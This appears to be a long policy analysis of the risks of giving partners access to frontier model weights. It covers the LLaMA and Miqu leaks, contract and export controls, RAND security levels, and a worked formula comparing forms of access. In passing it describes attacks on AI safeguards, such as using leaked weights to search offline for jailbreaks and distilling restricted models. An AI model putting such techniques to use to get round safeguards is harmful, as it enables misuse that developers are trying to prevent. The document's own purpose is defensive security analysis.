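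A developer could also protect part of the model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes freezing or encrypting a small set of safety-critical weights while the partner trains the rest. The paper does not cover attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that this would cost more than ordinary retraining. But a partner with money and skilled staff could afford to do it.

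In a split deployment, some of the model's layers stay on the developer's computers, so the partner never has a complete copy. This restores the developer's ability to revoke access, because the model can't run without those layers. The partner also needs a connection to the developer for every token, which slows the model and rules out air-gapped networks. If the hidden part is small, attackers can easily reconstruct it, and Casper and colleagues report that how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold is poorly understood.

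### Los Alamos and Apple

Two well-known arrangements look like transfers of frontier weights, but neither clearly gave the partner a model it could alter.

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. Scientists at Los Alamos and the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories were to share it. By August, Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, confirmed the move and the use of OpenAI's models (NNSA, 2025).

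The weights therefore run on a government computer. OpenAI and the laboratory described a shared research tool, and their announcements mention no right for scientists to read, copy or retrain the model. On that evidence, Venado is an on-premises deployment. It is not public whether the barriers around the weights are technical or only contractual. The laboratory runs one of the world's fastest supercomputers, so it could certainly retrain a model if it had usable weights. The risk from this model is modest by now, because OpenAI judged o3 below "High" in 2025 and its current models are far stronger.

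Google also handed less over to Apple than it first seemed. In January 2026, the companies announced in a joint statement that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). The models would run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing users' requests on protected servers. Many readers could reasonably have taken this to mean that Apple would run Gemini.

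In June, Apple's Amar Subramanya said that Apple had built its own models, trained them on its own data and refined them using Gemini's outputs. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) described Google's contribution as distillation. Apple holds the weights of the resulting models and can change them, but on this account Google need not have given Apple a usable copy of Gemini.

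Apple also runs some of these models in Google's data centres. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending Apple's privacy protections to Google Cloud with NVIDIA's help. In that part of the arrangement, Google houses the machines and Apple is the developer with something to protect.

Permitted distillation could suit other partners that want a model of their own. The partner keeps the new model, but the developer can refuse to answer questions on dangerous subjects, so the new model need not acquire all of the original's knowledge.

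Partners that mainly want control may not need a frontier developer to share a restricted model if a model with released weights is good enough for them. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December for customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks, compared with 55% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

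### What a contract can add

If a developer transfers weights, it has to rely on the contract for the controls that it would run on its own computers with an API. Some terms can prevent misuse, while others mainly help the developer identify who was responsible for it.

| Contract term | What it can prevent | What it can establish afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Few approved users and machines | Casual misuse by other staff, and some thefts | Who had access |
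| Classifiers and logs run by the partner | Some misuse by rogue employees, but none that the partner's leaders approve | Who asked for what, if the logs are intact |
| Regular security audits | Thefts that rely on weaknesses the auditors find | Whether the partner kept its promises |
| Proof of deletion | Later theft of the copies that the partner deletes | Whether the partner lied, if another copy appears |
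| A different mark in each partner's copy | Nothing directly, though it may deter a leak | Which partner's copy leaked, if the mark survives |
| Financial penalties | Nothing directly, though they may deter a partner with money to lose | Who pays |

Audits are the most useful of these if they happen before anything goes wrong. An inspector can check who can copy the weights, whether the partner's classifier is running, and whether the machines have an internet connection they don't need. Even a clean audit cannot rule out a copy on a machine the inspector never saw.

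A partner also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of the weights. An inspector can watch it wipe or destroy a disk, but no test can prove that no other copy exists. Deletion at the end of a contract is still worth requiring, because an honest partner might otherwise forget an old backup and leave it for an intruder to find.

The developer can mark each partner's copy with a different pattern of tiny changes to the weights that don't noticeably affect the answers. If a stolen copy turns up, the pattern identifies which partner it came from. But people routinely modify models, and Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after retraining, merging, pruning or storage at lower precision. Some marks in the weights are more robust, but a thief who combines several changes, or distills the model into a new one, may still remove them.

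A developer can also compare the weights of a suspicious model with its own to see whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues say this takes little compute for two particular models, although searching every model on a platform like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A match would show that somebody had copied the developer's model, but it would not identify the partner responsible if several had received identical weights.

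## Why leaked weights cannot be recalled

Even if a developer can prove which partner leaked its weights, that doesn't remove the copies. Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in 2024 both ended up on the open internet after their developers shared the weights with selected outsiders, and both stayed available.

### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Universities, government agencies and nonprofits could apply, and Meta decided case by case, according to CyberScoop. Approved researchers downloaded the weights to their own machines. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the models beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison.

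A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Everyone who downloads a file through BitTorrent also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. Users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face as well, and one proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page for the project.

Meta filed takedown requests, but days later the torrent was still up. According to Analytics India Magazine, the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files. This may have given Meta a good lead on who was responsible, but it couldn't help Meta remove copies from other people's computers.

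In June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what takedown notices it had sent, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own computers. They also complained that LLaMA refused few requests. It would write a note from a scammer posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

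The senators mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA. Stanford took it offline soon after release because it gave false and troubling answers. Stanford could do that because it ran the public demonstration itself, but Meta had no similar way to switch off LLaMA.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for RUSI, classifies the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure and blames human and technical errors. That seems too generous. Meta did not intend the leak, but somebody chose to post the link, and a developer that gives a file to many strangers should expect one of them to leak it.

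### Miqu

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make the model, so the company could quickly start work with a few customers.

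Mensch called the leaked model old, but The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model on most measures in early tests by users. On one benchmark, it came second only to GPT-4.

Mistral's response was relaxed. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its article. The leaked version carried a watermark, which may be how Mistral knew it came from a customer. Mensch didn't name the customer in his statement.

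The leaker had posted a compressed version, with the weights at reduced precision. Other users converted it to a format that is easier to retrain and began building on it. Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* page describes a model with 103 billion weights, made by interleaving Miqu's layers with copies of themselves. The page also links to a 120-billion-weight version and to a merger of Miqu with another model. These are all new files, so a website that searched only for exact copies of the original would miss them.

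In *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion about the Miqu leak, one user argued that removing the model was pointless because people already had it, and that keeping it online was a statement in favour of open access. A developer that asks for removal may therefore face people who will upload the model again on principle.

### Since Miqu

No later leak of weights from a selected partner seems to have become public. The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used someone else's access and never held the weights.

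This is only mildly reassuring. Developers rarely give partners a copy of their strongest models, so there have been few chances for such a leak. The two known cases also came to light because the leakers wanted everyone to have the model. A foreign intelligence service that copied a partner's weights would keep it secret, and the partner might never notice. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents of any kind involving frontier models.

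### Why the developer cannot get the copies back

Copying weights takes little time or money. The four LLaMA models together had 118 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, they filled about 236 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap hard disk. A much larger model, with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte and take a little over two hours to send over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second.

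Takedown requests work on companies that can be located and have a reason to obey the law, such as GitHub. They don't remove copies on private disks or on servers in countries whose courts ignore them. They still make casual users less likely to find a model, since the main websites refuse to host it, but the people a developer worries about most are also the most willing to look elsewhere.

Safety fixes don't reach leaked copies, because people who have a leaked copy have no reason to switch to a replacement that refuses more requests.

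The weights that the Mistral customer's employee posted still work. If the employee had posted an API key instead, Mistral could have cancelled it and made the post worthless within minutes. Anyone who had already used the key could have kept the answers but would have got no more.

A leak can also weaken the version the developer still controls. PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak* entry notes that leaked weights make attacks easier on systems that use the same model. Someone with the weights can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the chance of a refusal, and search for a jailbreak without sending the developer any requests. If the jailbreak also works through the API, the developer may not see it until it is finished.

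The developer's best response is probably to limit what a thief can do with the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can run its own copy on important programs and warn their makers before the thief can exploit the flaws. Project Glasswing has the same purpose, but a leak would make the work more urgent. The developer can only respond this way if it knows about the leak, so a partner's duty to report a suspected theft within hours matters more than its duty to pay damages years later.

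### The partner's security becomes the developer's

The standard work on protecting weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024). It identifies 38 distinct ways to steal them, including stolen passwords, software flaws, bribed or coerced employees, tampered equipment and physical break-ins. It also proposes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers it is likely to stop.

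| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One professional for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists for a year, with up to $10 million |
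| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists for several years, with up to $1 billion |

A thief needs only one copy and can take it from whoever guards it worst. If a developer at security level 4 gives its weights to a partner at level 2, a criminal gang that could not have robbed the developer now has a good chance of getting the model. The developer's spending on security does nothing to prevent this. A developer should therefore hold each partner to the level it would demand of itself for the same model. Many partners could not meet that level. A university laboratory, for example, usually isn't used to defending itself against criminal gangs, though a bank may be.

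RAND's 2026 guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists controls that a partner could adopt, including encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, using hardware-based encryption, limiting access by role, and keeping the weights on secure servers instead of local devices. Meta's arrangement for LLaMA was almost the opposite, since each researcher chose where to put the files.

These controls are better at stopping intruders than insiders. The Miqu leaker worked for a legitimate customer, and encryption does not stop someone who is allowed to decrypt. The partner can reduce this risk by letting most staff send requests to the model without giving them access to read the weights file, and by requiring two people to approve any copy.

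Weights could also leak through a partner's suppliers. Hurel and colleagues describe an attack, reported in August 2025, on Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that other companies had connected to their customer records. The attackers stole Drift's access tokens and used them to take large amounts of data from those companies. Hurel and colleagues also mention a contractor that left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone. The folder held no weights, and nobody is known to have misused it, but exposing a model file in the same way would have been irreversible.

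### The chance that at least one partner leaks

Suppose each partner has a probability p of leaking the weights in a given year, and the partners' leaks are independent. One partner avoids a leak with probability 1 − p, and all n partners avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 40 partners has a 1% risk of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 33%. If the same partners keep the weights for three years, the chance rises to about 70%. To keep the one-year chance below 5%, each partner's annual risk would have to be no more than about 0.13%, or one in 780.

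The 1% is only an illustration, since two public leaks are far too few to estimate p. Partners would also differ in risk. If all 40 had a risk of 0.1%, the total risk would be about 4%. If one had a risk of 20% instead, the total would be about 23%. A developer would then gain far more from dropping that partner or reducing its risk than from improving the other 39.

If leaks at the 40 partners are not independent, the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 1% to 40%. If all the partners relied on the same supplier and could leak only through it, they would leak together or not at all, so the chance would be 1%, the same as for a single partner. If instead a thief attacked one partner after another and stopped after the first success, at most one partner would leak, and the chance would be the sum of the individual risks, 40%.

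A shared supplier usually increases the developer's risk, because it adds a way in without closing the others. If the 40 partners keep their separate 1% risks and also share a supplier with a 5% chance of a breach that exposes the weights, the total chance of a leak rises from 33% to 36%.

PromptRiskDB notes that having more partners also makes a leak harder to trace. Giving each partner's copy a separate watermark makes tracing easier, but it doesn't change P unless it deters someone from leaking the weights.

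### What the law adds

Criminal law can deter a leaker who expects to be caught. Under US law, stealing a trade secret can bring up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. In February 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage for allegedly taking information about the company's AI data centres. Foreign spies who never enter the United States and leakers who stay anonymous have much less to fear.

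A contract binds only the people who signed it. Meta could have sued a researcher for breaking LLaMA's licence, but the people who downloaded the model from 4chan had never agreed to that licence. The threat of damages works better against a company like Mistral's customer, which has money and might otherwise be careless about how its employees handle the weights. But damages compensate the developer, not anyone later attacked with the model.

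Export rules apply earlier, when a developer wants to send weights abroad. The Biden administration issued a rule for this in January 2025. According to Perkins Coie, it required a licence to send a closed model's weights to any country if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations. It did not cover open-weight models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) let companies headquartered in a short list of trusted countries receive controlled weights without a licence, as long as they stored the weights in a facility that met specified security requirements and kept them out of countries under a US arms embargo. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* counts 18 allies in the most trusted group, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The rule also covered versions of controlled models that someone abroad had fine-tuned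 or compressed.

The rule never took practical effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and a new rule formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the removed parts include the category for model weights. The new rule deals mainly with chips, including their remote use by companies headquartered in China. The United States therefore no longer has a general licence requirement written for model weights.

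The government still has other powers, including export controls. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the government has long treated sending software code abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export, but it has not usually treated remote use of software that way. Transferring weights to a foreign partner fits the traditional idea of an export much better than giving that partner API access does.

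The Commerce Department could also write to a single developer, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Mayer Brown reports that the letter relied partly on a power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department could use the same power to require a licence for a planned weight transfer. The main legal objection to the June letter, that remote access isn't an export, wouldn't apply. Mayer Brown adds that the department could publish a control covering every model above some technical threshold.

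A new licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any such system from the start.

A licensing rule can block a risky transfer or require the partner to improve its security first. It does little after a leak, because the people sharing the weights will not apply for a licence.

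### How a leaked model loses its edge

Leaked copies never disappear, but the extra danger they create shrinks as better models become available to everyone. In July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA leak, Meta released the weights of the stronger Llama 2 to the public. In April 2024, less than three months after the Miqu leak, it released Llama 3. After these releases, a leaked copy of either model gave a criminal little beyond what anyone could download legally.

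The withdrawn export rule reflected the same reasoning. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted closed models, however much computing power had gone into them, if they were less powerful than the best open-weight models.

Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, so a leaked frontier model would probably lose most of its general advantage fairly soon. Its advantage in one dangerous subject could last longer. For example, if the developers of open-weight models filtered hazardous biology out of their training data, a leaked model that had learned it might remain the best available source of help with that subject long after newer models had overtaken it at everything else.

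## How much misuse risk each option adds

To compare the four forms of access, a developer has to estimate how often someone would misuse the model under each, then subtract the misuse that would have happened anyway. Good data exist for only a few inputs, so the estimates below are more useful for showing which inputs matter than for predicting harm.

### Subtracting what misusers can already do

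*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. The method was written for open-weight models, but it also works for sharing models with partners, such as a security firm that asks for the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws.

The developer starts by naming a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the threat might be an employee of the firm who breaks into hospital networks and demands a ransom. Next, the developer estimates how often criminals already do this and how well hospitals' existing defences work. It then looks for evidence that sharing the model would increase the risk. For example, it could remove the refusals from the best open-weight model, run both models on the same simulated hospital network, and count the attacks that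 only its own model completes. It also asks how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same model to fix the flaws first. Finally, it states its assumptions and how uncertain it is.

The added misuse risk depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow a comparison with existing technology or with a more restricted release, such as an API. The first helps the developer decide whether to share the model at all, and the second helps it decide whether the partner needs the weights. They also warn against assuming that an API is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

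"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024) applied its method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Its preliminary view was that open-weight models added little risk in finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. That view assumed that AI would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence, and models have improved greatly since then.

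The method leaves out the benefits of sharing and the downsides of refusing, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. A developer might reasonably accept a higher risk from a partner that protects hospitals than from one that wants a better chatbot. The method also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### A simple model of the four options

A short formula can combine the main factors:

expected extra misuses = q·a·s·T + l·A·R

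The partner term, q·a·s·T, covers misuse through the partner's own access, whether by its leaders, a rogue employee or an intruder with a stolen login. Here q is the chance that such misuse begins while the model is still ahead of open-weight models, a is the number of attempts per year, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. T is the number of years until somebody cuts the misuser off or the model loses its lead.

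The leak term, l·A·R, covers misuse by people who get their own copy of the model. Here l is the chance of a leak during the lead time, A is the number of attempts per year by everyone with a copy, and R is the number of years of lead left when the leak happens. For simplicity, the term counts every attempt as a success, since few safeguards would be left on a leaked copy.

Both a and A leave out misuse that existing tools would have allowed. If a rogue employee would attempt 1,000 break-ins a year and could carry out 900 of them with a downloadable model, a is the remaining 100.

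This example uses invented inputs: q is 2%, a is 100, A is 10,000 and the lead time is six months. A leak could happen on any day of those six months, so on average three months of lead remain, which makes R 0.25. T is also 0.25 if nobody can cut the misuser off.

| Form of access | s | T | l | Partner term | Leak term | Expected extra misuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 |
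| Fine-tuning access | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| On-premises deployment | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.45 | 5 | 5.45 |
| Weight transfer | 1 | 0.25 | 1% | 0.5 | 25 | 25.5 |

With these inputs, a developer would expect one extra misuse for every 250 partners with API access, and about 25 for each partner that receives the weights. Leaks account for 92% of the expected extra misuse for on-premises deployment and 98% for weight transfer. The expected numbers are averages over very different outcomes. In 99 cases out of 100 the weights don't leak and the extra misuse is small, but in the remaining case outsiders misuse the model about 2,500 times.

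Even if leaks were impossible, on-premises deployment would add more than 100 times as much risk as API access, because the misuser gets past more of the safeguards and has three months instead of a week.

A week is a plausible guess for T under API access, but real cases vary. The AI Security Institute took about three days to notice Mythos 5's attack, and the Discord group had access to Mythos Preview for at least two weeks. Anthropic didn't find a January incident until August, after a six-month lead would have run out. If all API misuse went unnoticed until the lead ended, the API total would rise to 0.05, still about a hundredth of the total for on-premises deployment.

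The formula also gives all misuses equal weight, although one attack on a power grid could do more harm than thousands of small frauds. To estimate harm, a developer would multiply each term by the average damage per misuse.

### Changing the inputs

The table below changes one assumption at a time and shows the expected extra misuses for each form of access.

| Assumption | API access | Fine-tuning access | On-premises deployment | Weight transfer |
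|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.004 | 0.04 | 5.45 | 25.5 |
| Partner ten times as likely to misuse the model | 0.04 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 30 |
| 0.1% chance that someone distills the model and the copy spreads | 0.504 | 0.54 | 5.95 | 25.5 |
| 100 outside attempts a year after a leak, not 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Lead time of three months, not six | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1.36 | 6.38 |

Distillation makes the biggest difference to API access. The table assumes a 0.1% chance that someone trains a student model on the answers and the student spreads, and that the student adds a fifth as much as the original. This adds 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5 to the API total, making it 126 times as high. Weight transfer then adds about 50 times as much risk as API access, down from more than 6,000 times. The weight transfer figure stays the same because someone who can copy the weights doesn't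 need to distill the model.

A developer should not take the very low API figure literally, because it assumes l is zero. Nobody has measured how likely a partner's staff are to distill a restricted model, or how much of Mythos's hacking ability a student model would acquire. For API partners, checking the logs for signs of distillation may reduce risk more than making the classifiers slightly stricter.

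The number of outside attempts is just as uncertain. Leaks dominate the weight transfer total only if outsiders would make more than 200 extra attempts a year. For the on-premises total, the threshold is 900. If someone posted the weights on a public forum, attempts could easily pass both thresholds. A spy agency that stole the weights and kept them secret might make fewer, more damaging attempts.

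Expiring keys would only slightly reduce the total risk of on-premises access. If a 30-day key cut T to 0.08, the partner term would fall from 0.45 to about 0.14, but the total would fall only from 5.45 to 5.14. To reduce the total much further, the developer would have to make theft of the weights less likely.

### How long a lead lasts

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity, using an index that combines several tests. In October the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the closest closed models as GPT-5.4 from March, with 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, with 162. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

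The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The measured lag depends on the date, because it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

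Other estimates are similar. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average general lag of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, and one of about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. A developer worried about a particular ability should use the lag for that ability, if anyone has measured it.

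Within cybersecurity, the lag behind the frontier also depends on the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short exercises and almost seven months on long simulated attacks. AISI considered the evidence from the long attacks weaker because it had fewer of them.

These lags probably understate how far a restricted model is ahead of open-weight models. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a partner receives a model two months before its public release, and open-weight models catch up three months after the release, the lead is five months rather than three.

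Mythos 5 is the best test so far, because Anthropic released it to only a few partners in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for anyone to download five months after Mythos 5 came out. Neither model completed the hardest network, so Mythos 5 may still be ahead on tasks these tests did not cover.

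A lead in months also doesn't show how large the advantage is, because a few months can be a large gap in ability when closed models improve quickly. A Lyptus Research study found that the length of hacking tasks AI can handle, measured by how long they would take a human, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trailed by the same 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate, a model with a six-month lead can handle tasks roughly twice as long, such as three hours instead of an hour and a half. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

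### Does a short lead make weight transfer acceptable?

If criminals will soon be able to download an equally good model, a leak does less extra harm. The model supports this argument more strongly than one might expect. With a three-month lead instead of six, a leak leaves outsiders half as much time on average. A leak is also half as likely to happen while the lead lasts. If leaks occur at a steady rate λ per year and the lead lasts L years, the chance of a leak is about λL and the average time left is L/2, so

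l·R = λL²/2

Halving the lead therefore cuts the expected number of misuses to a quarter, from 25.5 to about 6.4. With one month of lead left, the number would be about 0.7.

A developer could add less misuse risk by transferring an older model, but the lead over open-weight models that makes frontier weights dangerous is also much of the reason to want them. A partner that wants independence from its supplier, rather than the newest abilities, might still accept weights that open-weight models will match within weeks. It could almost as easily wait and download one of those models, though, without a contract or inspections.

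The main objection is that attackers can do a lot of harm in a short time. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, they publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (October 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could study such fixes and build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

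This was a controlled test with a model that anyone can download, so this kind of attack is now part of the baseline risk. A leaked frontier model would add only what GLM-5.3 and its successors can't do. But the test suggests that someone with a better model would not need months to cause serious harm, especially if the flaws the model found had no fix yet.

The formula also assumes that outsiders attack at a steady rate. Criminals who knew that their advantage would last three months would probably hurry. If they attacked twice as often, a leak would cause as much misuse in three months as it otherwise would in six. Some of the harm also outlasts the lead. For example, stolen medical records remain exposed after everyone has an equally good model.

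Defenders need the same months to prepare. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for organisations that can use the best closed models, and a leak shortens it. Defenders may have little spare capacity. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert discusses "Black October", a wave of critical flaws that came to light in October. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain, though he takes their effort as a sign that the system is working.

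On balance, a short lead is a good argument for giving a partner older weights but a weak one for giving away the newest. The risk is greatest in the first weeks, when attackers have a better model and defenders have had the least time to fix the flaws it can find.

### How RUSI's experts rate the risks

Experts' ratings are another way to compare forms of access. In 2023, Brammer's study charted types of risk against levels of access. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues published an Access–Risk Matrix for RUSI that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of threat. "High" means that the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps, and "low" means that it contributes little or only indirectly.

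The table shows some of their ratings. "Weaponisation" means using the model's abilities to cause real harm, and "persistence" means access that continues after it should have ended.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Jailbreaks | Tampering with the model | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | High | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium |
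| Reading its internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Altering its internals | Medium | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| Access to its computers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

The formula and the matrix agree on several points. Hurel and colleagues put querying among the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk, but rate its theft risk "medium" because of distillation. The formula gives a similar result once it includes a small chance of distillation. Hurel and colleagues also warn that access to the computers running a model is the hardest kind to detect and revoke, which fits the long T for on-premises deployment.

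The matrix and the worked example differ most on the risk of letting partners alter a model. Hurel and colleagues consider this the riskiest kind of access because an attacker can tamper with the model directly. In the worked example, fine-tuning adds far less risk than on-premises deployment, even though an on-premises partner isn't supposed to alter the model. One reason for the difference is that the matrix groups fine-tuning through a developer's service with full control over the weights. A developer can delete a fine-tuned model from its own computers but not from a partner's.

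The ratings also measure how much access contributes to an attack, not how many attacks would follow. Querying is rated "high" for jailbreaks because people carry them out by sending prompts. A jailbreak through an API raises s in the formula, but the developer may end the misuse within days. The ratings have only three levels, too few to show a difference of several thousand times, so querying a model and reading its weights are both rated "medium" for weaponisation.

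Evaluators can read a model's internals without the leak risk of a weight transfer if they work on the developer's own equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic. Hurel and colleagues include environments that prevent users from exporting data in their list of protections against theft. Such environments would keep l in the formula close to zero despite the deep access.

The matrix summarises expert judgement rather than measured rates of harm. It is based on three online workshops held between October and December 2025, and the project consulted 39 experts in total, including some from frontier developers. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to revision. They considered only independent evaluators and researchers testing closed models, so the ratings do not directly apply to other partners, such as banks or armies.

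Google supported the project, though the report states that its views are not necessarily Google's. A developer might welcome high risk ratings for deep access, since they help justify keeping evaluators out. But Hurel and colleagues argue for making deep access safer, not for blanket restrictions, and the high rating for theft risk when outsiders can read the weights would be hard to dispute regardless of who funded the work.

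The matrix is probably most useful as a checklist. The formula leaves out evaluation results, for example, which could show an attacker where a model's safeguards are weak.

### When the partner matters more than the form of access

The worked example gives every partner the same staff, intentions and security, and changes only the form of access, but real partners differ a great deal. Suppose a developer transfers the weights to a well-defended partner that has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, and puts an on-premises server at a badly defended partner that has a 2% chance of losing the weights from it. With the other inputs unchanged, the transfer adds 3 expected misuses and the server adds about 50. A developer that looked only at the form of access would wrongly conclude that the transfer was riskier.

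It is much harder for a bad partner with ordinary API access to be riskier than a typical on-premises partner. In the example, q·a is 2 expected misuse attempts a year. To reach 5.45 expected misuses, q·a would have to be about 2,700, because the safeguards stop nine attempts in ten and the developer ends the misuse within a week. Unless the partner distills the model, those controls limit the harm even if the developer has badly misjudged the partner.

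That changes if the developer lifts the safeguards and nobody reads the logs. If 90% of attempts succeed and the misuse goes on until the lead ends, q·a needs to be only about 24. A partner with a one in four chance of misusing the model 100 times a year would exceed that. API access would then carry about the same risk as a typical on-premises deployment.

The risk also depends on how many users a partner has. Suppose each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the model during the lead time. The chance that at least one user does so is 0.25% with 25 users and 22% with 2,500. If the small partner has fine-tuning access and the large one has only API access, the large one still adds about nine times as much risk. Anthropic's limit of 25 approved users in its most sensitive tier could therefore affect the risk more than whether a partner can fine-tune the model.

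In RUSI's analysis of who gets frontier access, the main groups are governments, independent evaluators, and the cybersecurity researchers and companies that defend systems. Each group raises risk through a different term in the formula. A government may protect the weights better than any company, which lowers l. But it can resist being cut off by the developer, which lengthens T, and its misuse could do more damage per attempt. Only uses that the contract forbids count towards q, so an agency that negotiates permission for offensive hacking lowers its calculated misuse risk even though the danger to its targets is unchanged.

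Evaluators often need the safeguards off, so s is close to 1. If q is still 2%, a is still 100, and someone stops the misuse within three days, as happened in the AI Security Institute's test, the partner term is only 0.016. Good monitoring can make up for much of the protection lost without classifiers, though three days is still long enough for a serious attack.

At a security firm, an employee attacking a stranger's network sends the model much the same requests as one testing a customer's network, so both s and T could be high even with classifiers and logs in place. Before giving such a firm a permissive model, the developer could ask it to register the systems it has permission to test, then restrict the model to connecting only to those. A rogue employee could still copy an exploit and use it elsewhere, but could no longer use the firm's access to attack a hospital directly.
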